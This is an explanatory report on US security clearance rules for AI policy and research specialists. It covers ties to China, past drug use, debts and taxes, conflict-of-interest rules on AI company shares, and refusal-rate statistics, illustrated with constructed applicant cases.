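*Mistrust and the Hunt for Spies Among Chinese Americans* (Waldman, 2019) provides the most useful count of outcomes, a Bloomberg News analysis of more than 26,000 decisions on contractors since 1996. The South China Morning Post ran the same article as *Suspected of spying for just being Chinese*, which gives the refusal rates.

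| Period | Applicants with ties to China | Applicants with ties to other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2009 | 44% refused | 44% refused |
| 2010 to October 2019 | 61% refused | 34% refused |

The two rates moved in opposite directions, so judges did not simply become stricter with everyone. The analysis cannot show how much of the gap came from stricter treatment of ties to China and how much from a change in the applicants. For example, more of them may have had close relatives in China.

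The 61 percent refusal rate is not a new applicant's chance of refusal. About 98 percent of all clearance cases end favourably, so a sample in which a third or more fail must consist mostly of contested cases. RAND notes that in some samples most appeals end in refusal, whatever the issue. The overall risk depends on how many China-linked applicants have to contest their cases, which the government does not publish. If one in ten did, a 61 percent refusal rate would mean that about 6 percent of the whole group failed; if half did, about 30 percent.

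The analysis also groups together everyone with a connection to China, "such as family or financial relationships", so it cannot show whether spending two years in Beijing would hurt the chances of clearance for a student with no family there.

The engineer's case took over 18 months from application to decision, the software supervisor's 32 months and the professor's almost 35, compared with an average of about eight months for a contractor's first Top Secret clearance. Contested cases are always slow, and three are too few to generalize from. But a one-year fellowship would have ended before any of these decisions.

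### What students believe

Students deciding whether to go to China have little of this information. The fullest account of what they believe is the US-China Education Trust report *America's China Talent Challenge* (March 2026), published by an eight-person working group. David Lampton, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, chaired the group, which included a former China coordinator at the State Department and a former CIA official.

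Between September 2025 and January 2026, the group consulted more than 50 organisations and individuals, including universities, the FBI and ODNI. Most of its members also travelled to Beijing to meet Chinese scholars and officials, as well as staff of American programmes. The US embassy in Beijing funded the project. Consultations are a good way to find out what people in the field think and fear, but they cannot measure how common a fear is among students or whether it is justified.

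The working group estimated that fewer than 2,000 Americans a year now study in China, most of them on short undergraduate programmes, compared with 11,000 in 2019. The PIE News' *US to face "critical shortage" of expertise on China* (2026) gives a figure of 1,749 for 2023/24 and a peak of nearly 15,000 in 2011/12. The working group warned of a critical shortage of China expertise within a decade, as specialists with long experience of the country retire.

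Concern about clearances cannot explain most of the fall. The number had dropped by about a quarter before the pandemic stopped almost all travel. The US government suspended Fulbright and Boren fellowships for study in China, many universities never reopened their programmes there, and some states restricted public universities' dealings with the country. China has refused visas to some scholars because of what they study. Clearances probably matter more to a smaller group, postgraduates who hope to work for the government and would once have stayed in China for years.

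The group found a widespread belief among the people it consulted that time in China rules out a clearance. It also found that agencies that need people with this experience struggle to recruit the best candidates, because applicants doubt that they are eligible or dread the longer wait. If so, the belief does harm even if it is wrong, because students who stay away from China will lack that experience when they later apply.

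The trust's executive director, Rosie Levine, told The PIE News that there is no "clear evidence" that experience in China hurts an applicant's chances. She also said that students' fear is real and that many avoid China out of caution. Her remarks are consistent with the working group's finding, which was about what people believe, not whether they are right.

Her remark should not reassure anyone too much, because nobody has published the figures needed to check it. DCSA could compare applicants who spent six months or more in China and have no relatives there with similar applicants who spent that time in Japan. It already has their addresses and the length and outcome of each case. Until someone does this, the main guide is the published cases, which suggest that study in China alone rarely decides a case but may lengthen it a lot.

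The working group wants senior officials to declare publicly that study in China serves the national interest. It also wants agencies to tell students more about the clearance process and the kinds of activity that may raise concerns. It accepts that the government cannot define an ideal way to study in China. Even a short list of those activities would help with the most common questions, such as whether to take a Chinese scholarship. That choice is harder to avoid now that the American fellowships are gone. The policy analyst's scholarships did not harm his case, but students are unlikely to learn this from a DOHA decision.

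### The counterintelligence case

Officials have good reason to look closely at time spent in China. The working group itself warned that Chinese intelligence agents have approached American students and, in a few documented cases, recruited them.

The best-known recruit is Glenn Duffie Shriver, an American who studied in Shanghai as an undergraduate and returned after graduating in 2004. He answered an advertisement seeking someone to write a paper on US-China relations. A woman who called herself Amanda paid him $120 for it and introduced him to two men who turned out to be intelligence officers. They encouraged him to look for a job with the US government.

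Shriver took the Foreign Service exam in 2005 and 2006 and failed both times, but the officers paid him $10,000 and then $20,000. In 2007 he applied to the CIA, and the officers paid him another $40,000. He never got the job or obtained any secrets. He pleaded guilty in October 2010 to conspiring to pass national defence information to China, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

Shriver had learned Chinese, lived in Shanghai and applied for public service, so he looked like the candidate that agencies say they want. Investigators ask returning students about small writing jobs and generous new friends because of people like him. The authorities stopped him before he had access to anything, so the case also supports carefully vetting people who have lived in China rather than banning them.

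Known recruits are a tiny share of the many thousands of Americans who studied in China in those years. But others may never have been caught, and even one spy inside the CIA could do enormous damage.

Chinese intelligence can recruit people who live outside China. Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst, was sentenced to seven years in April 2025 for selling dozens of sensitive military documents to someone who had contacted him through an online platform for freelance work. According to prosecutors, the contact came soon after he received his Top Secret clearance. Turning away China specialists would not have prevented this case.

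Living in China may also teach people to spot a suspicious approach. The linguist and the policy analyst each received an odd request from someone who seemed to be Chinese or was writing from China, and each reported it before he had a clearance. Two cases are too few to show that specialists are more alert than other staff, but security officers want people to report such requests.

### Taiwan, open sources and what they miss

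Many Americans now learn Chinese in Taiwan instead. This probably poses less risk to a future clearance, since Taiwan is an American partner and a student there does not live under the Chinese security services. People with family in Taiwan have less reason to be confident about getting a clearance. In DOHA's *ISCR Case No. 22-02603* (2026), the Appeal Board overturned the clearance of a man in his twenties who was born in the United States and grew up in Taiwan.

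His parents still lived there, both retired and without government connections. He called his mother every week and his father every month, and he had completed four months of compulsory military service in 2023. The Board ruled that the judge had underestimated these ties and the threat China poses in the region. Other applicants have succeeded. In *ISCR Case No. 23-01677*, Benson (2024) found an applicant with a sibling and an uncle in Taiwan eligible on foreign influence. Neither case was about study, so they give little reason to worry about a year at a language school in Taipei.

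The working group supports study in Taiwan but does not regard it as a replacement for study in mainland China. A student in Taiwan can become fluent and read everything published on the mainland, but will not see how a Chinese university, company or local government works from day to day.

Another option is to stay in the United States and rely on open sources. This works well for much of AI policy because China publishes its AI regulations and Chinese laboratories release papers and models. An analyst in Washington can compare a draft rule with the final one and see which duties officials removed. It is harder to tell from the text whether anyone enforces the rule or whether a company objected in private. Someone who has worked in Beijing may know whom to ask, or at least recognise a regulation that local officials will ignore.

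Open sources are also getting worse. The working group found that China is becoming more closed, with tighter censorship of academic work, the media and official data. That makes experience of living there more valuable, but also harder and riskier to get.

Nobody seems to have tested how much analysts lose by never living in China. A good test would compare forecasts by analysts who had lived there with forecasts by equally fluent analysts who had not. The working group's claim rests on the judgement of experienced people, many of whom built their careers on time in China or run programmes there. They are probably right that some knowledge is hard to get from a distance, but an agency cannot yet precisely weigh the value of that knowledge against the security risk.

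### The State Department's assignment restrictions

A clearance has not always allowed a specialist to work on China. For years the State Department cleared some diplomats on condition that they not serve in or work on a particular country. A New York Times article, *Asian American officials cite unfair scrutiny and lost jobs in China spy tensions*, describes a diplomat named Wong who was under such a ban. He had graduated from West Point, served with the Army in the Balkans, grown up in a Chinese-speaking household and studied in China.

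Security officers made these decisions in secret, using information from the original clearance process, and never gave the exact reasons. The restrictions affected thousands of diplomats over the years, including many Asian Americans. Andy Kim, now a senator, has said that when he worked at the State Department he received a letter barring him from working on Korean issues, which he had not asked to do.

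In March 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken ended the practice of attaching such restrictions to new clearances. The department kept a separate counterintelligence review for people it assigns to countries where the spying threat is high. A diplomat with relatives in Shanghai can therefore still lose a posting to Beijing, but the decision now applies to that posting rather than to the diplomat's whole career.

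### China-related AI work

A specialist in Chinese AI can do much of the work without a clearance.

| Work | Clearance | Effect of Chinese ties |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing Chinese AI laws, papers and company announcements at a think tank | None | Mostly useful |
| Testing Chinese models at CAISI | None listed for some posts; TS/SCI for some cyber, chemical and biological ones | Little in the first kind of post; close scrutiny in the second |
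| Setting technical limits in chip rules at BIS | Depends on the post | Depends on the post |
| Tracing smuggled chips with the help of intelligence | Required | Close scrutiny, especially of contacts in the chip trade |
| Assessing Chinese AI policy for the Director of National Intelligence | TS/SCI | Close scrutiny of all recent contacts |
| Discussing AI with Chinese officials as a diplomat | Top Secret | Close scrutiny at entry; later official contacts are part of the job |

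Work that draws most on knowledge of Chinese officials tends to require the highest clearance. Judges also hear a lot about AI in these cases. The background facts in the engineer's case, for example, included a statement that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. An applicant whose Chinese friends work in AI can expect an adjudicator to see the field as a target for spies.

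Suppose Anna, the invented applicant with a British degree and a British partner, had instead taken her master's degree in Beijing on a Chinese government scholarship. In this version, she has no partner or relatives abroad, but she messages two former classmates every month. One works for a private AI company in Hangzhou. The other lectures at her old university and is writing a paper with Anna on how to test AI models.

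The degree and the scholarship probably wouldn't stop Anna from getting a clearance. Her contact with the lecturer is a bigger problem, because it is frequent, current and about a technology the US government wants to protect. An adjudicator could reasonably decide either way, depending on what else the university does. If Anna ends the friendship the week she gets a job offer, the adjudicator may discount that, as the Appeal Board did with the wife's phone calls. If the paper came out years ago and the two have drifted apart, her case looks more like the linguist's.

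A China specialist can improve her chances of being cleared without cutting off any of her Chinese contacts. She could keep a dated list of them, save the drafts she sends to her co-author, and write down any strange request when she receives it.

Levine thinks the United States loses out when people like Anna stay at home. She told The PIE News that "innovation is happening in China whether American policy makers like it or not", and that without people there the United States risks falling behind on new technologies and relying on outdated information. The career of Dennis Wilder, a member of the working group, shows that a China specialist can work in national security. He studied Mandarin in Hong Kong and later ran East Asian affairs at the National Security Council before taking a senior post at the CIA. But relations with China were easier then, and Hong Kong was less of a concern.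 In 2019 the Appeal Board reversed a clearance because of relatives in Hong Kong, and it told judges to consider the territory's present situation instead of its British past.

A specialist who prefers to keep her friendships in China can still advise the government from a think tank. Officials can invite her to an unclassified meeting and ask what a new Chinese regulation means, and her answer may be better because she talked to someone in Beijing the week before.

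## Do past drug use or money troubles rule people out?

Neither past drug use nor money trouble automatically rules out a clearance, and SEAD 4 gives applicants credit for stopping drug use and starting to repay debts. Current illegal drug use automatically disqualifies an applicant, and some agencies' hiring rules also exclude people for drugs they took years ago.

### Current use and past use

Guideline H covers illegal drugs, misuse of prescription and non-prescription drugs, and the use of other substances that impair the mind or body. Officials worry that a drug may cloud someone's judgement and that a person who ignores drug laws may ignore other rules. Because of the second worry, an adjudicator may object to marijuana use even when it harmed nobody.

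The guideline applies to every drug on the five federal schedules, from Schedule I, the most tightly controlled, to Schedule V. Besides drug use itself, a positive test, buying or selling drugs, an unfinished treatment programme or a diagnosis of substance use disorder can raise a concern. The guideline separately lists use while holding a clearance and failing to "clearly and convincingly commit" to stopping.

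A 2008 law known as the Bond Amendment forbids agencies from granting or renewing a clearance for anyone who is currently an "unlawful user of a controlled substance" or an addict. The Security Executive Agent applies this ban at every clearance level, and no agency can waive it. The law also restricts access to SCI for people who have spent at least a year in prison for a crime or left the armed forces under dishonourable conditions, but agencies can waive those restrictions in deserving cases.

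SEAD 4 does not define how recently someone must have used drugs to count as a current user. The closest thing to a cutoff is the date an applicant signs the SF-86. In December 2021 guidance, which Judge Dorsey (2026) quotes in *ISCR Case No. 26-00010*, the Director of National Intelligence encouraged agencies to tell applicants to stop using marijuana once they sign the form. Under the guidance, recreational use before then may be relevant but is "not determinative". Someone who smoked marijuana the night before signing is not automatically barred, but will struggle to show that the habit is over.

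Adjudicators weigh past drug use mainly by how long ago it was, how often it happened and whether the person intends to do it again. SEAD 4 sets no minimum period of abstinence. An applicant can point to a long gap, occasional use or a pattern of abstinence. The directive also lists steps that can help, such as avoiding the people and places connected with the drug use and signing a statement that accepts any future use as grounds for losing the clearance. A researcher who tried marijuana twice at university has an easy case. Someone who used it daily until last month has a harder one because, even if they are just as sincere about stopping, they can show only a month of abstinence.

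The applicant's stated intent to keep using marijuana decided the case before Dorsey. The applicant, aged 31, had a state medical marijuana card and took about five milligrams at bedtime to stop nightmares caused by post-traumatic stress disorder. He disclosed this on his form in July 2025, in his interview in August and in written answers in December. Each time he was still using marijuana and said he intended to continue, although he also said he would stop if he had to.

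Dorsey was sympathetic and counted the medical motive in the applicant's favour, but refused the clearance in May 2026. The applicant had offered to stop using marijuana if required, but this did not help him because he had kept using it at every stage of the process. If he had changed his treatment when he signed the form, he would have been abstinent for ten months by the time of the decision.

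### Why a lie can do more harm than the drug

Past drug use matters less as time passes, but a lie on the SF-86 is recent, deliberate and told to the agency deciding whether to trust the applicant. The lie also suggests that the applicant might hide a mistake with classified files, and anyone who knows the truth could use it to blackmail them.

Under Guideline E, refusing to give full and truthful answers will normally lead to an unfavourable decision. Guideline H contains no such presumption about past drug use. The CIA's *Careers Overview* page lists lack of candour, which includes underreporting and inconsistent answers as well as outright denials, as the top reason the agency withdraws job offers.

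Suppose an applicant smoked marijuana until 2025 but writes that she stopped in 2021. Her former housemate then tells the investigator that she smoked at a party last year. An adjudicator who might have forgiven the drug use now also has to consider why she gave a false date. SEAD 4 credits applicants who correct an answer promptly and in good faith before they are confronted, so the best time to fix the date is before the interview.

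Bad advice from a lawyer or security adviser, but not from a friend, can also be mitigating if the applicant cooperated fully after learning what the rules required.

### Marijuana's legal status in December 2026

Recreational marijuana is still illegal under federal law, including in states that license shops to sell it. On 23 April 2026, the Justice Department moved only medicines containing marijuana that the Food and Drug Administration has approved and products covered by a state medical marijuana licence from Schedule I to the less restrictive Schedule III (Justice Department, 2026). In late October, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) began giving federal approval to more than 900 medical dispensaries, as Zimmermann reported in *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries* (2026).

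The government has also proposed moving the rest of marijuana to Schedule III. A hearing on the proposal opened on 29 June, and DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* page (2026) lists transcripts for 11 days of it. Angell (2026) reports in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* that the parties had filed their final briefs by 6 November, but the judge had not yet ruled.

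None of this has changed the clearance rules. The Director of National Intelligence told agencies in 2014 that changes in state law do not alter the guidelines, and the 2021 guidance kept that position. Arnold & Porter's *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants* (2026) concludes that the April order has no practical effect on clearance holders, because Guideline H covers all five schedules. John Berry, a clearance lawyer, reaches the same conclusion in ClearanceJobs' *Marijuana Reclassification and Security Clearances* (2026). He adds that an executive order removing marijuana from SEAD 4 could change that, but that nobody had proposed one.

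The firm's argument leaves open how medical patients would be treated. Guideline H is about illegal use and misuse, and many people with clearances take prescribed controlled drugs. The 2017 directive and the 2021 guidance were written too early to address whether an adjudicator should now treat marijuana use by a patient with a state card as lawful. Dorsey's decision came five weeks after the April order and does not mention it. Until the Security Executive Agent says otherwise, a patient would be unwise to rely on the card. The CIA states that its ban includes prescription medical marijuana.

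Recreational users would gain little even if all marijuana moved to Schedule III, because taking Schedule III drugs such as ketamine and anabolic steroids without a prescription is still illegal. A bill introduced in September would go further and prevent people from being denied federal jobs or security clearances over past marijuana use, according to Angell's *People Couldn't Be Denied Federal Jobs Or Security Clearances* (2026).

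### How long do agencies expect people to abstain?

Several agencies publish a minimum time that applicants must have gone without using drugs. These are hiring requirements, separate from the clearance decision, so a person who fails the FBI's rule may still be able to get a clearance at the Pentagon.

The CIA now asks only that candidates not use marijuana on or after the day they sign the SF-86. *Ask Molly* (2023), an advice column on the agency's website, gave a stricter rule of 90 days without marijuana before applying. Candidates who find the older page may wait three months unnecessarily.

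The FBI is stricter. Its *Employment Eligibility* guide, last updated in April 2024, requires a year without marijuana anywhere in the world and ten years without any other illegal drug. According to ClearanceJobsBlog's *DEA Drug Use Policy for Potential Applicants*, the DEA requires three years without marijuana, at least for people who work on its contracts, though it may allow for mitigating circumstances.

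NSA's rule on past drug use is unclear. The agency's *Suitability Process* page gives no time period and says that its security team decides by SEAD 4. *Prequalification Questions*, a screening form on the careers site that NSA recruits through, covers marijuana use in the last 90 days and other drug use in the last year. But ClearanceJobs' *National Security Agency NSA Drug Policy* (2024) quotes NSA forms under which any illegal drug use in the past 12 months, including marijuana, makes a candidate unsuitable. Someone who last used marijuana six months ago would pass the screening form but fail the 12-month rule, and should ask a recruiter before applying.

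| Employer | Marijuana | Other illegal drugs |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | None from the day of signing the SF-86 | None for 1 year before applying |
| NSA | Unclear: 90 days or 1 year | Probably 1 year |
| FBI | None for 1 year before applying | None for 10 years before applying |
| DEA contracts | None for 3 years | None for 10 years |
| Clearance rules alone | No fixed period | No fixed period |

### Psychedelics and unprescribed stimulants

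The 2021 guidance that reassured marijuana users does not mention psychedelics. An applicant who has taken LSD, psilocybin mushrooms or MDMA has to rely on the ordinary terms of Guideline H, which are the same for every drug and allow a single use years ago to be mitigated. But the hiring rules treat these drugs much more severely than marijuana. The FBI's ten-year rule would exclude a 31-year-old who tried one of them at 22.

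An adjudicator would probably see taking small doses of a psychedelic every few days to concentrate better as worse than taking one large dose, though the person doing it may think of it as milder. This is because adjudicators consider frequency under Guideline H, and a regular schedule is harder to describe as an experiment.

Drug use abroad can count against an applicant even where it is legal, as when a researcher takes psychedelic truffles in Amsterdam, where shops sell them openly. Guideline E lists activity that is legal in another country but illegal in the United States as conduct that could expose a person to pressure. Being open about it removes most of that pressure, but the drug use still counts under Guideline H.

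Unprescribed stimulants are easy to overlook because many students think of them as study aids. Taking a housemate's Adderall to finish a thesis is misuse of a prescription drug, and selling a housemate a few pills is distribution, which is harder to explain. Someone who takes their own prescription as directed has nothing to mitigate under Guideline H.

The guideline has a mitigating condition for people who abused a prescription drug after a severe or prolonged illness for which a doctor had prescribed it. Someone who took another person's pills before an exam will not qualify and must rely on how long ago it was and how rarely it happened.

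The waiting periods for hiring are shorter for stimulants than for psychedelics. The Secret Service, which names Adderall and Ritalin, wants at least one year since the last misuse, or three years if the misuse was prolonged. The CIA asks for one year. The FBI may disqualify people for misuse within one year or abuse within three, but its guide does not explain the difference between misuse and abuse, so a student who took pills every week for a term could not be sure which period applies.

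### A constructed case: marijuana 14 months ago

Leo, a hypothetical 29-year-old AI evaluator in California, smoked marijuana about once a month from 2021 until 10 October 2025, buying it from a licensed shop. On 10 December 2026, he signs an SF-86 for a Top Secret post in a Pentagon policy office.

Leo is not a current user, so the Bond Amendment does not bar him. He lists the dates, frequency and purchases, and signs a statement that he will not use drugs again. An adjudicator would probably approve him. Four years of monthly use is more than an experiment, but he never used daily, and he stopped more than a year before anyone asked him to. His case would be weaker if he told the investigator that he saw nothing wrong with an occasional joint and might go back to it.

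The use could still cost him an interim clearance, in which case he might wait the full eight months for access to classified files.

Leo's options elsewhere depend on the employer. He has met the FBI's marijuana rule since October 2026, but he could not work on a DEA contract until October 2028 unless special circumstances applied.

Suppose he also took psilocybin once, on 1 June 2024. The CIA's one-year period ended in June 2025. The FBI's ten-year period runs until June 2034, so that single use would keep him out of the bureau almost eight years longer than four years of monthly marijuana use would.

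### Do drug rules keep technical talent away?

People who want looser rules often argue that the government loses engineers to Silicon Valley because of its drug standards. The best-known version comes from James Comey, who said in 2014, when he was FBI director, that he needed good people to compete with cybercriminals and that "some of those kids want to smoke weed on the way to the interview". The remark appears in Ganjapreneur's *FBI Loosens Cannabis Policy for New Hires*, a trade-press story about the bureau relaxing its marijuana rule seven years later. Comey was in a position to see the bureau's recruiting, but he was giving his impression rather than a count of the candidates it lost.

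The most relevant survey, ClearanceJobs' *(Uncleared) and Confused*, covers young adults in general. It polled 905 US citizens aged 18 to 30 in six states and Washington, DC, in February 2023. Forty percent had used marijuana in the past year. One in five said they had decided not to apply for a job requiring a clearance because of the marijuana policy, and one in ten said they had withdrawn an application.

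The last figure is hard to believe. It would mean that more than a million people, a tenth of all such young people in those places, had withdrawn an application for a cleared job. Some respondents probably misread the question or were thinking of any job with a drug test, so the one-in-five figure is doubtful too. ClearanceJobs is a recruiting site, so it also has a commercial interest in the subject.

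Other answers in the survey are more plausible. About a fifth said that having to report drug or alcohol use would stop them from applying, a larger share than for a polygraph or a background investigation. Most did not know what the policy was, and after learning it a quarter said it would put them off. According to a 2020 RAND study quoted by ClearanceJobs, some people may stay away because they wrongly believe that using marijuana in a state where it is legal excludes them. Clearer information would help those people without any change in the rules.

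There appears to be no published survey of drug use among AI researchers, or of how many technology workers avoid cleared jobs because of drug rules. In the ClearanceJobs survey, 37 percent of respondents with or pursuing a degree were in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The report says demographic differences did not affect most results, so it gives no sign that technical graduates are unusually put off. But a 22-year-old with an engineering degree in Texas may not have much in common with a machine-learning specialist in San Francisco, so this may not hold for AI researchers.

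Any future survey would also have to separate the effect of drug rules from the effect of pay. An engineer who earns several times a government salary has a strong reason to stay in that job whether or not he uses marijuana.

### Debt, tax, gambling and unexplained wealth

Guideline F deals with money. A person in serious debt may be tempted to sell secrets, and someone who ignores bills may also ignore security rules. Money trouble can also be a symptom of problems such as gambling, alcohol abuse or mental illness.

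The guideline sets no amount above which debt becomes a problem. Ignoring a $4,000 credit card debt for three years is a failure to meet an obligation, but having a large mortgage and paying it on time is not.

| Problem | What raises a concern | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | Being unable or unwilling to pay; a history of missed payments; living beyond one's means | A cause largely outside the person's control, if they acted responsibly; a good-faith repayment effort; a documented dispute over the debt |
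| Tax | Failing to file or pay; filing a fraudulent return | An arrangement with the tax authority that the person is keeping to |
| Gambling | Borrowing to gamble or to pay gambling debts; hiding losses | Counselling, with clear signs that the problem is under control |
| Unexplained wealth | A lifestyle, rise in net worth or transfers that known legal income cannot explain | Proof that the money came from a legal source |

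Any of these problems may count for less if it is old or unlikely to recur. Debt can be mitigated if it had a cause outside the person's control, such as redundancy, divorce, a medical emergency or identity theft, but the person must also have acted responsibly. An applicant who lost her job is in a much better position if she called her creditors to agree smaller payments than if she stopped opening their letters.

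Gambling can cause trouble under Guideline F even at legal casinos or betting sites. Compulsive gambling can also fall under Guideline I, which covers psychological conditions, so an applicant may face questions under both.

Unexplained wealth matters because a spy may have more money than his salary can account for. The same concern could affect someone who left an AI company at 28 with $2 million from selling shares. That money is legal, and someone who kept the sale records and tax returns can quickly settle the matter by showing where it came from.

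Clearance lawyers often say finances are among the most common reasons for refusal, but there seems to be no recent public, government-wide breakdown by guideline. Refusals would be hard to count that way anyway, because a statement of reasons may cite several guidelines. For example, a person who hid a debt could face concerns under both Guideline F and Guideline E.

Agencies can add their own financial conditions. The FBI automatically disqualifies people who have failed to file a tax return, failed to pay court-ordered child support or defaulted on a government-insured student loan.

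### Student loans, grants and cryptocurrency

Guideline F does not mention student loans, so the ordinary rules on debt apply. A researcher who owes $90,000 and makes every payment is meeting her obligations. If the lender has agreed to postpone payments, she is not behind, and a letter confirming the agreement should resolve most concerns. Default is much more serious and disqualifies applicants to the FBI.

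Irregular income is common in AI governance, where some people live on a series of grants and short contracts. This is not a problem in itself under SEAD 4. The usual danger is unpaid tax, because many grants and fellowships, unlike wages, are paid without income tax withheld, and recipients have to set money aside and pay the government during the year. Someone who spends the whole grant, even on ordinary expenses, can owe many thousands of dollars the following April.

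An $80,000 grant paid as a single deposit may also need explaining. The grant agreement shows who paid it and why. If the funder is foreign, the foreign-influence questions apply as well.

The 2017 directive does not mention cryptocurrency either. An investor who bought bitcoin with savings, kept the records and paid tax on the gains has a legal source of income. But if someone's net worth rose by $300,000 through anonymous wallets and a trading site that has since closed, and the records are missing, an investigator may be unable to confirm the source, and under SEAD 4, doubt counts against the applicant. Unreported gains create a tax problem, and large losses with borrowed money look much like gambling. An account with an exchange based abroad may also count as a foreign financial interest.

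### A constructed case: $30,000 of unpaid tax

Ruth, a hypothetical independent researcher, lived on grants in 2023 and 2024. Nobody withheld tax from them, and she spent most of the money on rent and childcare. She filed both federal returns on time but could not pay the $14,000 she owed for 2023 or the $16,000 she owed for 2024.

In September 2025 Ruth agreed a plan with the Internal Revenue Service to pay $500 a month, starting in October. By the end of December 2026, when a defence contractor sponsors her for a Secret clearance, she has made all 15 payments due. Ignoring interest and penalties, she has repaid $7,500, still owes $22,500 and will finish in September 2030 at that rate. She also paid her 2025 tax in full.

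Guideline F clearly applies, because Ruth failed to pay tax when it was due. But she also meets the mitigating condition for this situation, which requires her to have an arrangement with the tax authority and keep to it, but not to have paid off the debt. She would probably be approved. Her clean 2025 return may help as much as the payments, since it shows that the debt has stopped growing.

Her better argument is that she filed honestly, asked for a payment plan more than a year before she needed a clearance, and never missed a payment. Low pay and childcare costs explain the debt, but she cannot easily argue that it was outside her control, because she knew that tax was due.

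The plan's date matters a great deal. If Ruth had set it up in December 2026, the week before signing her form, she would have almost no record of keeping to it. An adjudicator could also suspect that she acted only to get the job. Missing three payments in the summer would hurt her case similarly.

An adjudicator who still had doubts could approve Ruth on the condition that she submit regular financial statements. SEAD 4 lists this among the extra measures an agency can require when it has only partly resolved a concern.

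If Ruth had owed the same amount but been too anxious to file her returns, her position would be worse. The government would not have known what she owed, and the FBI would exclude her automatically. Owing tax on returns she had filed is not on the FBI's list of automatic disqualifiers.

### Shares in AI companies

A researcher who leaves an AI company for government may still own valuable shares in it. The shares rarely cause a clearance problem, because they have a legal source and owning part of an American company creates no foreign tie. The obstacle is conflict-of-interest law, which ethics officials apply separately from the clearance process, including to federal jobs that need no clearance.

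A federal criminal statute bars government employees from taking a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse or a child under 18. A model evaluator who owns shares in a developer therefore cannot test that developer's models. She might also have to stay out of a decision about a competitor if the result would clearly change the value of her shares.

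She can withdraw from those matters, sell the shares or ask for a waiver. Withdrawing works well for someone who spends a tenth of her time on the company, but it is little use at CAISI or NSA, where the job is to test the leading developers' models.

An early employee who sells shares that were once worth almost nothing may owe tax on nearly the whole sale price. She can postpone the tax by putting the money into permitted investments, such as government bonds or diversified funds, if officials issue her a certificate before she sells. Shares in a private company are harder to sell, because she may need the company's permission or have no buyer. An exemption for small holdings covers publicly traded shares but not private ones.

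Even if new officials sell, ethics rules generally keep them out of matters in which a company they worked for during the past year is a party, unless the agency authorises them to take part.

A person can therefore have a Top Secret clearance and still be unable to do the work the agency hired her for. The clearance investigation will not resolve this, so she needs to talk to the agency's ethics office before she accepts the offer.

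## How many people does the process keep out, and who are they?

Agencies refuse clearances to roughly 2 percent of the people whose cases reach a decision. The citizenship rule keeps out far more of the people who work on AI in the United States. Citizens who never apply or who give up while waiting barely appear in official statistics.

| How people are kept out | Best available figure | Main weakness |
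|---|---|---|
| They are not citizens | Most people in the US with PhD-level AI expertise are foreign-born | Many have since become citizens |
| They never apply | 1 in 5 young adults in a 2023 survey blamed the marijuana policy | Doubtful answers, and not about AI researchers |
| They withdraw while waiting | No official number; 6.0% of Navy cases in 2017–19 had neither a favourable nor an unfavourable outcome | Mixes withdrawals with pending cases and job changes |
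| An agency refuses them | About 2% across the system in 2026; 0.0% to 8.5% by agency in fiscal 2015 | Agencies count refusals differently |
| An agency revokes their clearance | 0.1% to 2.3% by agency in fiscal 2015 | Based on a kind of review that has almost ended |

### Non-citizens

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 study from the Institute for Law & AI, examines how the government could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis. It cites earlier research that found that most PhD-level AI talent in the United States is foreign-born and that immigrants founded two thirds of the top AI start-ups.

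These figures overstate the exclusion, because foreign-born researchers who have become citizens can apply like anyone else. The Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China, grouped researchers by where they took their first degree instead. It found that 38 percent of the leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had taken that degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. The country of a first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and some of those with Chinese degrees will now be US citizens.

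Neither figure is specific to governance researchers. The share of non-citizens among them may be lower than among engineers at the leading AI companies. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that researchers at safety non-profits are more likely to be citizens than those at large technology companies, partly because small organisations struggle to sponsor visas. But a British lawyer with ten years' experience in American AI policy would still be ineligible without American citizenship.

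Becoming a citizen takes years and doesn't remove every obstacle. The mechanical engineer who lost his case in July 2026 had taken 16 years to become a citizen, and he was still ruled out because his parents were in China.

### Limited access authorisations

Executive Order 12968 makes one narrow exception to the citizenship rule. An agency with a compelling reason may give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to classified information for a specific programme or contract. This is called a limited access authorisation and is not a clearance.

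The agency must be able to investigate the past ten years of the person's life, and it can't show them anything that the United States would not release to their own country. For contractors, the skill must also be rare and urgently needed, with no citizen readily available who has or could get a clearance.

Access stops at Secret. It excludes intelligence information, communications security material and nuclear weapons data.

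Suppose a defence contractor wants to hire a Canadian who is one of the few experts on a particular way of attacking AI models. She might be able to read Secret test results for one contract, if the US government would share them with Canada. She could not read intercepted messages about who was using the attack, move to another contract on the same authorisation, or take one of CAISI's TS/SCI posts. A Chinese citizen with the same skill would have almost no chance of getting even that limited access, since the United States releases very little classified information to China.

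### Official refusal and revocation rates

The government used to publish clearance refusal rates for the main intelligence agencies. In fiscal 2014, the rate was 9.2 percent at the National Security Agency, 6.5 percent at the CIA and 0.1 percent at the FBI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015).

The following year's report was the last to name the agencies. Jones, in *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, reproduces its figures.

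| Agency, fiscal 2015 | Refused | Revoked |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | 7.0% | 0.6% |
| NSA | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| National Reconnaissance Office | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| FBI | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| State Department | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The CIA's refusal rate was 85 times the FBI's, but the two rates are not directly comparable. ODNI explained that the FBI and the State Department may drop a candidate during the suitability review, before the clearance decision, and do not count that as a refusal. An applicant who fails the FBI's ten-year drug rule may therefore not be counted in its refusal rate.

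The two columns also have different bases. Refusals come from first applications, and revocations come from periodic reinvestigations. Continuous vetting has now replaced those reinvestigations, so the old revocation rates are a poor guide to the chance of losing a clearance today.

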